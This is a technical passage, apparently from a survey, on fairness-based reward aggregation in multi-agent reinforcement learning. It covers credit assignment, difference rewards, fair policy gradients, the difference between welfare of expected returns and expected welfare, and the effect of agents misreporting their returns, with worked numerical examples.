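Output was about the same for values of $\rho$ between 1 and −1 and rose at −10, although the agents still harvested too many apples. Moving close to maximin therefore didn't reduce this team's output. But Harvest is an easy test. In the two-agent version, equality was between 0.88 and 0.99 under every method, including selfish training. When returns are that similar, raising the smallest is nearly the same task as raising the total. Maximin would reduce the total return most in a team with a member that the others can barely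 help, and none of these experiments includes such a team.

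## How each rule tells an agent which actions helped

Teams trained on the sum probably fell short of their best total partly because teammates act at the same time, so an agent can't easily tell whether its own action raised or lowered the team objective.

### Noise and lazy agents

Wolpert and Tumer (1999), in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, considered large systems in which every agent's reward is the value of the whole system's objective. So many agents affect that value that the effect of one agent's action is hard to detect. Wolpert and Tumer measured this problem with a ratio called learnability. Its numerator is how much the reward changes, on average, when only the agent's own behaviour changes, and its denominator is how much the reward changes when only the other agents' behaviour does.

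Suppose an agent finds an action that adds 1 to its return, while each teammate's return varies independently between episodes with a standard deviation of 1. In a team of five, the four teammates add noise to the sum with a standard deviation of 2. In a team of 101, that standard deviation is 10. The number of episodes needed to detect the gain rises with the square of the noise, so the agent in the larger team needs about 25 times as many.

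A shared reward can also teach an agent to do nothing. Most training methods make an action more likely when the reward that follows is higher than usual. If a teammate eats an apple while the agent stands still, training makes standing still slightly more likely. These accidental rewards cancel out over enough episodes, because the teammate would have eaten the apple anyway. But an agent that becomes idle early may never discover that its work would help.

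Researchers call such a member a lazy agent. Its first attempts to work can even lower the team's reward, for instance by getting in the way of a teammate that already harvests well. Some of the seven agents that Xu and colleagues trained on the sum in Cleanup fit this description, since they neither harvested nor cleaned.

### How much each member's return counts

The choice of aggregate affects credit because it determines how strongly each member's return influences everyone's training. Write $V_j$ for agent *j*'s expected return from the start of the episode, and $A_j$ for its advantage, the extra return it can expect from a joint action. To increase an aggregate *W*, agent *i* changes the adjustable numbers $\theta_i$ in its policy in this direction:

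$$\nabla_{\theta_i} W = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \, \nabla_{\theta_i} \log \pi_i(a_{i,t} \mid s_t) \sum_{j} w_j A_j(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big], \qquad w_j = \frac{\partial W}{\partial V_j}$$

The gradient of $\log \pi_i$ is the direction that makes agent *i*'s chosen action more likely. The inner sum adds up all members' weighted advantages. Training makes the action more likely if this sum is positive and less likely if it is negative. The weight $w_j$ is the derivative of the aggregate with respect to agent *j*'s expected return. The last two columns of the table give the weights at policy A, where the returns are (10, 10, 1).

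| Aggregate | Weight on agent *j* | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nash welfare (logarithmic form) | $1/V_j$ | 0.1 | 1 |
| Alpha-fairness, alpha = 2 | $1/V_j^{\alpha}$ | 0.01 | 1 |
| Maximin | 1 for the worst-off, 0 for the rest | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an action has an advantage of +2 for agent 1, +2 for agent 2 and −0.5 for agent 3. The weighted total is +3.5 under the sum, −0.1 under Nash welfare, −0.46 at alpha = 2 and −0.5 under maximin. Training on the sum makes the action more likely, while training on any of the others makes it less likely.

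The logarithm doesn't change how Nash welfare ranks policies, but it does change the size of the weights. Without it, each agent's weight is the product of all the other agents' returns, which gives 10, 10 and 100 at policy A. The ratios between the weights are the same, but the weights grow quickly with the size of the team. If seven agents each ate 17 apples, every weight would be about 24 million, compared with 1/17 with the logarithm.

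Maximin's weights can change abruptly. If two agents have returns of 5 and 5.1, all the weight is on the first. A training step that changes the returns to 5.2 and 5 shifts all the weight to the second, and the next step may shift it back. When agents tie for the lowest return, the derivative doesn't exist, so the algorithm has to choose which of them to help.

### Difference rewards

The weights don't separate an agent's effect on the returns from everything else that happened in the episode. Difference rewards are designed to do this. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (2026) credits the idea to Wolpert and Tumer and defines the reward as the team's reward minus what the team would have received if the agent hadn't acted. In practice, not acting usually means taking some default action $c_i$:

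$$D_i = W(a_i, a_{-i}) - W(c_i, a_{-i})$$

Here $a_{-i}$ stands for the other agents' actions, which are the same in both terms.

Suppose agent 1's default action leads to policy B's returns of (7, 6, 4). Agent 1 could instead help agent 2 without lowering its own return, take a resource that agent 3 was using, or rearrange the work so that every agent gets 5. The last three columns give the difference reward for each choice.

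| Agent 1's action | Returns | Sum | Nash welfare (log of product) | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help agent 2 | (7, 9, 4) | +3 | +0.41 | 0 |
| Grab from agent 3 | (12, 6, 2) | +3 | −0.15 | −2 |
| Equalise | (5, 5, 5) | −2 | −0.30 | +1 |

Under the sum, agent 1 gets the same credit for helping agent 2 as for taking from agent 3, whereas under Nash welfare it gets positive credit only for helping.

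Maximin gives no credit for help that doesn't reach the worst-off agent. Agent 1 could raise agent 2's return by half without any loss to the team, but maximin wouldn't reward it for learning how. If agent 1 can't affect agent 3, all its actions get zero credit, so it can't learn from them. Adding a small multiple $\varepsilon$ of the average, as Zhang and Shah did in their factory experiment, restores some credit. With $\varepsilon$ set to 0.1, helping agent 2 gets a credit of +0.1.

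Under maximin, the credit for an action also depends on returns that the agent may not control. If agent 3's return were 8 instead of 4, the same help to agent 2 would raise the minimum from 6 to 7 and earn +1. The credit would still be +3 under the sum. It would also stay at +0.41 under Nash welfare, because the logarithm of an unaffected agent's return is the same before and after the help and cancels. With the raw product instead of logarithms, the credit would rise from 84 to 168.

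The weighted score and the difference reward for the same action can have opposite signs. At (7, 6, 4), the Nash weights are 1/7, 1/6 and 1/4, so grabbing from agent 3 scores 5/7 − 2/4, or about +0.21, but its difference reward is −0.15. The score measures the effect of grabbing slightly more often, while the difference reward measures the effect of always grabbing. If agent 1 grabs in 30% of episodes, the expected returns are (8.5, 6, 3.4). Their product is about 173, the highest for any frequency of grabbing, compared with 168 for never grabbing. An algorithm that uses the weights therefore has to take small steps and recalculate the weights as returns change.

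Garrido-Merchán proves that difference rewards don't change the team's pure equilibria, the joint choices from which no single agent can raise the team objective by switching actions. When an agent compares two of its actions, the subtracted term is the same for both and cancels. This holds for any fixed default action and any common objective, including all three aggregates. Difference rewards can therefore reduce the noise under maximin, but they can't give agent 1 a reason to help agent 2.

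Calculating a difference reward requires knowing what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A simulator can replay the episode, but this takes a lot of computation with many agents. A 2018 method, COMA (counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients), estimates the answer instead. As *Measuring Counterfactual Credit* explains, COMA trains a critic, a network that predicts the team's return for each action an agent could take. An action's credit is its predicted return minus the average prediction over all the agent's actions, weighted by how often the agent takes each one. If agent 1 takes the default action half the time and helps or grabs a quarter of the time each, the average sum is 18.5. Helping then gets a credit of +1.5 and the default action gets −1.5.

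The default action can be hard to choose when actions are continuous quantities, such as a motor's speed, and there is no obvious way to do nothing. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) picks the default at random from actions the agent has taken before and uses a critic to estimate the team's return under that default.

Removing an agent's contribution can also change the conditions in which its teammates work. In *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026), several regional agents pass their outputs to a global agent, which writes the final report. To calculate a difference reward, the system drops one regional agent's output and generates the report again. The global agent then has an incomplete set of inputs, which never occurs in normal use, so the difference partly measures how well it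 handles missing input.

Difference rewards needn't add up to the team's result either. In an example from Garrido-Merchán, three agents produce 14 together. The team would produce 8 without agent 1, 8 without agent 2 and 11 without agent 3. The difference rewards are therefore 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15 because more than one agent gets credit for the same joint gain. When agents duplicate each other's work, the rewards can instead add up to less than the team's result. If two agents clean the river and one would have been enough, neither earns credit for cleaning, although the team would have no apples if neither had cleaned.

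The Shapley value avoids both problems. It averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could have joined the team, and gives the three agents about 5.67, 5.67 and 2.67, which add up to 14. But computing it requires the team's result with and without the agent for every group of teammates. There are 4 such groups in a team of three and 512 in a team of ten, so practical methods sample only some of them.

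### Learning to do the job before learning to share

Zimmer, Glanois and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained separate agents on fair aggregates by using weighted advantages. Their method works with any aggregate that has suitable derivatives. They worried that the combined signal would give an agent conflicting information, since the agent couldn't tell whether a good or bad result came from its own behaviour or from its teammates'. They therefore gave each agent two policies:

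- **The self-oriented policy** learns to raise the agent's own return and uses only the agent's own rewards.
- **The team-oriented policy** learns to raise the aggregate. It receives the agent's observations, its neighbours' estimated returns and the action probabilities that the self-oriented policy recommends.

During training, the agent repeatedly picks one of the two policies at random, follows it for a while and then updates it. The probability of picking the self-oriented policy falls steadily from 1 at the start to 0 at the halfway point, so the agent learns to collect rewards before it learns when to leave some for others. If the agent later falls behind its neighbours, the team-oriented policy can copy the self-oriented one.

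Zimmer and colleagues tested this in a game called Matthew Effect, where ten agents of different sizes grow bigger and faster as they collect resources, which widens any early lead. They used alpha-fairness with alpha at 0.9 and a generalised Gini rule whose weights halve with each rank, so the poorest agent counts 512 times as much as the richest. Over five runs, agents with two policies achieved higher total return and greater equality under both aggregates than agents that trained a single policy on the aggregate. Performance dropped when the researchers replaced the self-oriented policy with an untrained network, so the advantage depended on what that policy had learned.

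They also trained nine traffic lights on a three-by-three grid of junctions, where each light's reward is the negative of the waiting time at its junction. The Gini rule can handle these negative returns without adjustment because its weights depend only on the order of the returns, whereas alpha-fairness needs an adjustment. Training with the Gini rule produced the lowest waiting times of all the methods tested.

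The method is less suited to Cleanup. Each agent estimates its advantages from its own rewards and observations, ignoring the effects of teammates' actions. Zimmer and colleagues prove that training comes within some distance of the best achievable score, but that distance depends partly on the error from ignoring these effects. The error could be large in Cleanup, where most of the benefit of cleaning goes to teammates.

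### The fair policy gradient

Xu and colleagues, in the paper on altruism, derived the training direction for Nash welfare when each agent may put less weight on its teammates than on itself. Agent *i* replaces its usual advantage with:

$$A_i^{\text{fair}} = \frac{A_i}{V_i} + a \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{A_j}{V_j}$$

As before, *a* is the weight on teammates. In each round, the agents play several episodes, and each agent's critic estimates that agent's expected return and advantages. Each advantage is then divided by the expected return from the start of the same episode. Each agent adds up the results and updates its policy.

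Xu and colleagues built two algorithms on this formula. Fair MAA2C follows the formula directly, and its training was noisy, with several steep drops in the number of apples. Fair MAPPO limits how far a policy can move in one update, and was more stable. They acknowledge that they have not proved that either algorithm converges, and that using the fair advantage in MAPPO's update rule is inconsistent with the theory behind that rule.

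They suggest that dividing by $V_j$ makes credit easier to assign because it shrinks the part of the signal that comes from other agents' rewards. This is true only for some agents, because the formula also divides agent *i*'s own advantage by $V_i$, its expected return. When *a* = 1, teammate *j* therefore counts $V_i/V_j$ times as much as agent *i* itself. At policy A, agent 3 gives each teammate a tenth of the weight it gives itself, while agent 1 gives agent 3 ten times the weight it gives itself. If all expected returns are equal, all weights are equal, and the signal is as noisy as under the sum.

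This may explain why the fully cooperative team, with *a* = 1, ate the fewest apples under Fair MAPPO. Its agents had similar returns, as its low Gini index shows, so the division did little to reduce the noise. A smaller *a* reduces the noise from teammates regardless of their returns.

### Alpha-fair updates with a guarantee

In their later work on alpha-fairness, Xu and colleagues supplied the missing proof for a different algorithm, the fair version of the trust-region method described earlier. Each round of training has four steps:

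1. The team plays a batch of episodes with its current policies.
2. Each agent's critic estimates the agent's expected return and advantages.
3. The algorithm divides each advantage by $(\nu + V_j)^{\alpha}$, where $\nu$ is a small positive constant, and adds up the results to get one fair advantage for the whole team.
4. The agents update their policies one after another, in a random order. Each picks the change that most improves the fair advantage, minus a penalty for moving far from its old policy.

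The guarantee rests on a lower limit for the change in the team objective *J*:

$$J(\text{new}) - J(\text{old}) \;\geq\; \text{predicted gain} - C \times \text{size of the change}$$

The predicted gain comes from the fair advantages, and *C* is a constant large enough to cover the error in the prediction. An agent can always keep its old policy, which makes both terms on the right zero. The best available update therefore makes the right-hand side at least zero, so the objective can't fall. Xu and colleagues also prove that the objective converges and that any joint policy the process settles on is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can raise the team objective by changing its policy alone.

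Such an equilibrium can still be far from the best joint policy. In Escape Room, where three agents must pull a lever at the same step to open the door, doing nothing is an equilibrium under the sum, because an agent that pulls alone loses 1 and doesn't open the door.

The proof assumes that states and actions are finite, that every agent sees the full state, that rewards are positive and bounded, and that every action keeps some minimum probability. The algorithm must also know the advantages exactly. Requiring positive rewards rules out Cleanup's usual fines, so Xu and colleagues used a version in which the beam sends its target to a random starting position.

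The constant *C* shows how much fairness slows training. If advantages are at most 1, the discount factor is 0.99 and $\nu$ is 0.1, *C* is about 111 times as large for Nash welfare as for the sum, and about 511 times as large at alpha = 1.5. Part of this increase comes only from scale, since the weights themselves can reach 10 for Nash welfare and about 32 at alpha = 1.5. After adjusting for scale, the penalty for changing a policy is still 11 to 16 times as large as for the sum, so the idealised algorithm has to take much smaller steps.

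The two practical versions, alpha-fair HATRPO and alpha-fair HAPPO, avoid calculating *C*. HATRPO sets a fixed limit on how far each policy can move, and HAPPO removes the incentive to move it further. Both rely on estimated advantages, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover either.

Xu and colleagues tested alpha at 0.5, 1 and 1.5, and compared the results with HATRPO and HAPPO trained on the sum and with Fair MAPPO. In Harvest, agents trained with the fair versions ate slightly more apples than those trained on the sum and had a lower Gini index. Higher values of alpha generally made returns more equal, except for HAPPO at 1.5. In Cleanup, higher alpha again made returns more equal, but agents trained with the fair versions ate only minimally more apples. The shaded ranges in the plots show variation over a moving window of training, not between separate runs, so small gaps between methods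 may be due to chance.

Fair MAPPO, which has no guarantee, did about as well as alpha-fair HATRPO in Harvest on both measures. Its agents ate more apples there than alpha-fair HAPPO's, though the apples were shared less equally, and it seemed to outperform both fair trust-region algorithms in Cleanup. The guarantee therefore didn't lead to better results in these games.

### Clearer credit or dependence on the slowest learner

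The Cleanup result also weakens the case that fair weights make credit easier to assign. In the paper on altruism, the team trained on Nash welfare ate three times as many apples as the team trained on the sum. In the study that used HATRPO and HAPPO, the gap nearly disappeared. The comparison isn't exact because the two studies used different versions of Cleanup, but it suggests that much of the original gap came from the learning algorithm rather than the sum.

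Fair weights can also hurt performance. Xu and colleagues saw it fall significantly when alpha was above 1, and HAPPO's apple count in Cleanup dropped sharply at 1.5. They explain that the weights of above-average agents shrink towards zero, so the whole team's training depends on its worst learners. If those agents explore badly or get stuck, every agent's training signal becomes erratic.

The size of the weights makes this plausible. With $\nu$ at 0.1, as in their experiments, an agent with an expected return of 0 has a weight of 10 at alpha = 1, and a teammate with an expected return of 20 has a weight of about 0.05. The poorer agent counts about 200 times as much, and at alpha = 1.5 about 2,850 times as much. If the critic overestimates the poorer agent's return by just 0.1, that agent's weight halves at alpha = 1 and falls by nearly two-thirds at alpha = 1.5.

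The balance between these effects depends on which agent is learning. Suppose the team is following policy A, and each agent's return varies independently between episodes with a standard deviation of a fifth of its average. One agent then finds an action that adds 1 to its own return. The table shows the effect of this gain on the training signal divided by the noise from the other two agents' returns, a ratio similar to the one Wolpert and Tumer proposed. A higher ratio makes it easier for the agent to tell that its action helped.

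| Aggregate | Agent 1 (return of 10) | Agent 3 (return of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Nash welfare | 0.35 | 3.5 |
| Alpha-fairness, alpha = 2 | 0.05 | 35 |
| Maximin | 0 | No noise |

Nash welfare makes agent 3's credit ten times as clear as the sum does, and agent 1's only somewhat less clear. At alpha = 2, noise from agent 3 almost hides agent 1's gain, and under maximin that gain has no effect on the signal. If agent 3 is a robot with a failing battery that can't improve, the extra clarity is no use, and its teammates learn little about their own work.

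High values of alpha caused no such trouble in the Harvest experiment by Wei and colleagues, probably because agents with similar returns have similar weights. Their formula also takes a root of the combined returns, which keeps the weights bounded when one return is close to zero.

For teams with less equal returns, Xu and colleagues found that smaller updates partly solve the problem. In Cleanup, they set HATRPO's limit on policy changes ten times lower for alpha = 1.5 than for the other settings. They also propose freezing the best learners' policies while the worst catch up, but haven't tested this. Generalised Gini weights are another option, because the largest weight is fixed in advance, however close to zero a return falls.

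A designer can also combine a fair aggregate with counterfactual credit, so that the weights determine whose return matters and the critic estimates what each agent's action changed. Zimmer and colleagues did this by training COMA on their Gini rule. In an easy scheduling task, this method and another with a central critic left the least inequality. In Matthew Effect, which has ten agents, both did much worse than agents with separate self-oriented and team-oriented policies. Zimmer and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of scaling up a central critic.

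## Whether returns must be fair on average or in every episode

The fair training rules described so far weight each agent by its expected return. A team can look fair by that measure even if every episode leaves one member with nothing, as long as it isn't always the same member. Nash welfare and maximin can each be applied either to expected returns or to the returns within each episode, and a designer has to choose which.

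### Two objectives under one name

The designer can average each agent's return over episodes and then apply the rule, or apply the rule within each episode and then average the scores:

$$W\big(\mathbb{E}[R_1], \dots, \mathbb{E}[R_n]\big) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[W(R_1, \dots, R_n)\big]$$

Fairness on average corresponds to the welfare of expected returns, which economists call ex-ante welfare, and fairness in every episode corresponds to expected welfare, which they call ex-post welfare. As *gTLO* (2022) notes, the two are equal for linear welfare functions, such as the sum, but generally differ for others.

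Suppose two agents can organise a job in three ways. With fixed roles, agent 1 eats while agent 2 works, and the returns are (10, 0) in every episode. With alternating roles, a coin flip before each episode decides who eats. With shared work, both agents eat and work but lose time switching, and the returns are (4, 4).

| | Fixed roles | Alternating roles | Shared work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected returns | (10, 0) | (5, 5) | (4, 4) |
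| Sum | **10** | **10** | 8 |
| Product of expected returns | 0 | **25** | 16 |
| Expected product | 0 | 0 | **16** |
| Smallest expected return | 0 | **5** | 4 |
| Expected smallest return | 0 | 0 | **4** |

On expected returns, both fair rules select alternating roles. Within episodes, both select shared work. The sum is indifferent between fixed and alternating roles.

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare to avoid calling a policy fair when it is unfair in every episode. Siddique, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue instead that only the welfare of expected returns guarantees fair treatment. They assume that fair treatment means fair expected returns, which is the point in dispute. Research on fair teams mostly uses expected returns too, as *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*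 (2025) does for both rules.

Expected welfare doesn't guarantee that every episode is fair or even tolerable. Returns of (8, 8) in half the episodes and (0, 0) in the rest have an expected minimum of 4, the same as shared work. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) makes this point about choosing where to put a facility. Its ex-post measure is the average of the largest cost anyone bears, which is weaker than requiring fairness in every outcome. A designer who wants a floor in each episode must add it as a separate constraint.

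The product, geometric mean and logarithmic forms of Nash welfare can rank policies differently when they are applied within each episode and then averaged. Suppose a policy gives (1, 1) in half of all episodes and (9, 9) in the other half. Its expected product is 41, higher than the 36 of a policy that always gives (6, 6), even though each agent's expected return is 5 rather than 6. The expected geometric mean is 5, which puts the variable policy below a steady (6, 6) but above a steady (4, 4). The expected logarithm puts it below (4, 4), level with a steady (3, 3).

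For two agents, the expected product equals the product of the expected returns plus a term for how the returns vary together:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_1 R_2] = \mathbb{E}[R_1]\,\mathbb{E}[R_2] + \text{Cov}(R_1, R_2)$$

With alternating roles, one agent's good episode is always the other's bad one, so the covariance is −25, which cancels the 25. If returns vary independently, the covariance is zero and the two products are equal. In *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026), which studies how to divide uncertain prospects between people, the allocation with the highest Nash welfare on average also has the highest Nash welfare after the fact. That isn't guaranteed for a team whose members compete for the same apples.

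Even in that setting, whether an allocation meets other fairness standards on average doesn't determine whether it meets them in individual outcomes. The same paper describes an allocation in which nobody prefers another's share on average, but this holds in only about 1% of outcomes. In a second allocation, somebody prefers another's share on average, but nobody does in 99% of outcomes.

### Diamond's objection

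Harsanyi's theorem leads to the sum, which ranks fixed and alternating roles equally. The earlier objection that a group may reasonably prefer the coin flip comes from Diamond (1967), *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, a comment on Harsanyi's article. Diamond rejected the independence premise, at least for groups.

The objection supports applying Nash welfare or the minimum to expected returns, since both then score alternating roles above fixed roles. But it counts as much against calculating welfare in each episode and then averaging as it does against the sum, because expected Nash welfare and the expected minimum are 0 for both arrangements.

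One reply is that the lottery doesn't improve any outcome, because whichever way the coin lands, one agent ends the episode with 10 and the other with nothing.

Another reply is that Diamond's group could never act on the result of the coin flip. Once the coin has given agent 1 the good role, the group faces a fixed assignment again. Since it prefers a flip to a fixed assignment, it should flip again. Diamond's defenders can answer that agent 2 has already had its chance. That seems right, but it makes the group's choice depend on what happened earlier as well as on the outcomes still available.

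A third reply is to keep the sum but change the utilities. Losing a fair draw may be less bad for someone than being passed over, in which case the sum is higher with the lottery. This works for people who care how they are treated, but a trained agent's return doesn't depend on whether it was treated fairly unless the designer adds a reward for that.

Expected welfare has a different weakness. It selects shared work, although each agent's expected return is 4 with shared work and 5 with alternating roles. This is hard to justify for robots that meet every day, but easier if a return of zero does lasting damage, for example when the returns stand for deliveries of medicine to two households.

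Sometimes returns can be fair on average but not in any single episode. In an example from *Fair Prophets*, a decision-maker chooses between an agent who would get 1 and an agent who would get 2. Maximizing the sum means always serving the second. Maximin on expected returns serves the first with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, which gives each an expected return of 2/3. If only one agent can be served per episode, the smaller return is always 0, so the expected minimum is 0 under every policy and can't be used to rank them.

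The two objectives differ less when the designer measures returns over a longer period. Over ten episodes, coin flips leave the worse-off agent with a total of about 38 on average, compared with 40 under shared work. From 16 episodes onwards, the worse-off agent's expected total is higher under coin flips. Strict turns overtake shared work after two episodes, with returns of (10, 10) against (8, 8). A team that stays together for thousands of episodes therefore has little reason to insist on fairness in each one, if its members can make up for a bad episode later.

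### Why the policy has to remember

Most reinforcement learning relies on the Bellman recursion:

$$V(s) = \max_a \Big( r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big] \Big)$$

For the sum, the best value from state *s* is the current reward plus the discounted best value from the next state *s′*, so earlier rewards don't affect the best action. But expected Nash welfare and the expected minimum can't be computed by adding up a value from each step, so the best action can depend on what each agent has already received, as in the earlier example of agents with 90 and 10 apples. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) traces this observation to a 1982 paper by White.

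Fan and colleagues show how much Nash welfare a policy can lose by ignoring past rewards. In their example, one of *n* agents, chosen at random, first receives a reward of 1. Later, the policy leaves out one agent and gives 1 to each of the others. A policy that uses past rewards can leave out the agent who was already rewarded, so everyone ends with 1. A policy that uses only the current state leaves out the right agent with probability 1/*n*, and otherwise one agent ends with nothing. With five agents, its expected Nash welfare is 0.2, compared with 1 for the policy that uses past rewards.

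In this example, the forgetful policy is already optimal for expected returns if it leaves out an agent at random, because every agent's expected return is then exactly 1. More generally, expected returns depend only on how often the team takes each action in each state at each step, and a policy with no memory of past rewards can reproduce any achievable set of frequencies. Mandal and Gan use these frequencies to compute fair policies when they know how the environment works. Siddique and colleagues aim to maximize the welfare of expected returns, which doesn't require memory of past rewards, but they still add the rewards so far to the state.

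For expected welfare, adding the rewards so far restores a recursion. If *x* lists what each agent has received by step *t*, then:

$$V_t(s, x) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[V_{t+1}(s',\, x + \gamma^t r)\big], \qquad V_T(s, x) = W(x)$$

The aggregate applies only once, at the final step *T*. This makes the set of situations to learn about much larger. If each of five agents may have eaten between 0 and 100 apples, there are more than 10 billion possible combinations of totals for each ordinary state. Agents that act separately must also know their teammates' totals.

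In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2023) derive a recursion that tracks time and accumulated reward in this way. They report that, for smooth aggregates and a fixed number of agents, their algorithm finds an approximately optimal policy in pseudopolynomial time, so the running time stays manageable as long as the numbers in the problem, such as the largest possible return, aren't too big.

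### A hardness result and an algorithm

Fan and colleagues prove that, without such restrictions, no efficient algorithm can get arbitrarily close to the highest expected Nash welfare unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. The proof starts from the problem of dividing indivisible items among agents, which earlier work had shown to be just as hard to approximate. The items arrive one per step, and each action gives the current item to one agent. Finding the best policy then means finding the best division, so the problem is hard even when nothing is random.

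Suppose five items are worth 5, 4, 3, 3 and 3 to either of two agents. The best division gives one agent the first two items and the other agent the rest, so each gets 9. With many items and agents, the search for the best division may take impractically long. Assigning each item by coin flip gives each agent an expected return of 9 without any search.

Fan and colleagues propose Welfare Q-learning, which stores a table of each agent's estimated future return for every state and action, and keeps a running total of what each agent has received in the current episode. At each step, it adds each agent's total to its estimate for each action, and picks the action whose sums give the highest welfare. The method is not guaranteed to find the best policy.

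Suppose two agents' totals so far are (8, 2), and the estimated future returns are (4, 1) for one action and (1, 3) for another. The first action has the higher product of future returns, 4 against 3. When the totals are added to the future returns, the second action has the higher product, 45 against 36.

The tests of Welfare Q-learning used a single learner that served several users. In one simulation, a taxi carried one passenger at a time, and each route counted as a user. In the other, the learner collected gold, gems and swords, and each resource counted as a user. Welfare Q-learning had the highest average Nash welfare in both, ahead of a version that used the same table but ignored the running totals. In the taxi simulation, training on a weighted sum produced the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because the taxi favoured the closest routes. Switching between routes at fixed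 intervals did almost as well as Welfare Q-learning in the taxi simulation, but not in the resource simulation. Learning slowed as the number of taxi routes grew.

The table stores averages, so the method doesn't always maximize expected welfare. If one action leads with equal probability to (10, 0) or (0, 10) and another leads to (4, 4), the table lists the first as (5, 5). At the start of an episode, before the running totals can affect its choice, the algorithm picks the first action, which has an expected Nash welfare of 0.

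### A ledger across episodes

In Escape Room, three of five agents lose 1 at the lever so that the other two can gain 10. Every successful episode is therefore unequal, and the team can be fair only across episodes. Totals that restart with every episode can't help with this, so Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a "standing ledger".

The ledger holds a running average of every agent's return per episode. An agent enters its own return and an estimate of each teammate's. Write $G_i$ for agent *i*'s own average and $G_j$ for a teammate's. The agent then calculates how far ahead it has been, as a fraction:

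$$\text{ahead}_i = \frac{a_i}{a_i + c_i}, \qquad a_i = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} \max(G_i - G_j, 0), \qquad c_i = |G_i| + \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} |G_j|$$

Training reduces the agent's positive rewards by $\kappa$ times this fraction, where $\kappa$ sets the ledger's strength. (The formula includes a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) If the same two agents always escape, the averages are (10, 10, −1, −1, −1), and the fraction is about 0.38 for those two and 0 for the others. A reward of 10 then counts as about 6.2 with $\kappa = 1$ and −5.3 with $\kappa = 4$, so at the higher setting an agent that keeps escaping has a strong reason to let others escape.

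The ledger takes effect only after some agent's average return exceeds 2 per episode. When it took effect from the start, it discouraged the first agent that earned anything, and the agents never began to cooperate.

In a five-agent team with inequity aversion but no ledger, the same two agents escaped in every episode. With the ledger, every agent escaped in at least a quarter of episodes, and all eight runs met the study's test for a shared role. The worst-off agent's average return rose from −1 to about 1.3, while the total return fell from 17 to about 13. Nash welfare, calculated from average returns, rose from about 7.0 to 7.5. Calculating welfare for each episode and then averaging would not have shown the improvement, because every successful episode is still unequal.

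Across the configurations tested, teams with the ledger reached between 69% and 80% of the highest possible total. The paper's detailed figures show that the teams lost roughly a quarter of that total, although its main text puts the result "at about a quarter of the optimum".

The loss came from poor coordination, as the agents had no way to agree on whose turn it was. Each of the five agents pulled the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35. If they chose independently, exactly three would pull it 18% of the time, which matches the observed rate. Neither letting a team's policies see their own standing nor replacing the private ledgers with one shared record of true returns changed the total much.

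In Cleanup, Mohamed and colleagues tried 24 ledger settings on a benevolent team in which a few agents did most of the cleaning, and none clearly improved on the team without a ledger. The four strongest settings cut the total from 1,551 apples to between 481 and 830, and the poorest agent gained nothing. Mohamed and colleagues attribute this to cleaning being continuous work that doesn't come in turns.

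## Whether a member can gain by misstating its returns

The comparisons so far have taken every agent's returns as given. But a designer often gets them from reward functions that other people wrote and scaled. Returns on the wrong scale can change which policy the team follows, and each rule is vulnerable to a different kind of error.

### What each rule has to compare

*Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 1977) shows that the choice of rule depends on which comparisons between individuals are possible. Suppose a planner can compare individuals' gains but not their levels of utility, and so can tell who gains more from a change but not who is better off. Adding a different constant to each individual's utilities then doesn't affect any comparison the planner can make, so the ranking must stay the same.

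They combine this requirement with Pareto optimality, anonymity and a form of independence, under which the comparison between two options depends only on the utilities under those two. The sum is the only rule that satisfies all four. If the planner can instead compare levels but not gains, and the rule must also be separable and not always side with the best-off, leximin is the only possible rule. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, adds that without anonymity, any weighted sum is possible when gains are comparable.

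Nash welfare requires a meaningful zero for each agent, but not a common unit or comparable levels. Weymark and Tsui (1997) showed in *Social welfare orderings for ratio-scale measurable utilities* that if all utilities are positive, a continuous ranking that satisfies a weak Pareto condition must follow a weighted product of utilities, and anonymity makes the weights equal. If utilities can also be negative, a single individual must dictate the ranking. Fines that push returns below zero therefore complicate the arithmetic and also remove the justification for Nash welfare.

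Generalised Gini rules need a common unit and comparable levels, but not a meaningful zero. Roberts points out that, as a result, such a rule can't become more averse to inequality as inequality grows. If returns of (10, 10) and (8, 14) are equally good, then (9, 12) and (6, 18) must be just as good, because their departures from 10 are half and double those of (8, 14). A Gini rule with weights of 2/3 and 1/3 scores all four pairs at 10.

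Maximin ignores amounts, but this practical advantage may be small. According to d'Aspremont and Gevers, once a planner can compare individuals at all, the rules do not really differ in how hard it is to obtain the information they need.

### False units, levels and fallbacks

A member can influence a rule's choice by misstating whatever the rule compares. The table shows which of the three earlier policies, A (10, 10, 1), B (7, 6, 4) and C (5, 5, 5), each rule selects when one agent's report is wrong. In the last row, the rules apply to gains over the agents' fallbacks, and the other agents' fallbacks are zero.

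| Report | Sum | Nash welfare | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accurate | A | B | C |
| Agent 3 multiplies its returns by 10 | C | B | A |
| Agent 1 divides its returns by 10 | A | B | A |
| Agent 3 claims a fallback of 3 | A | C | C |

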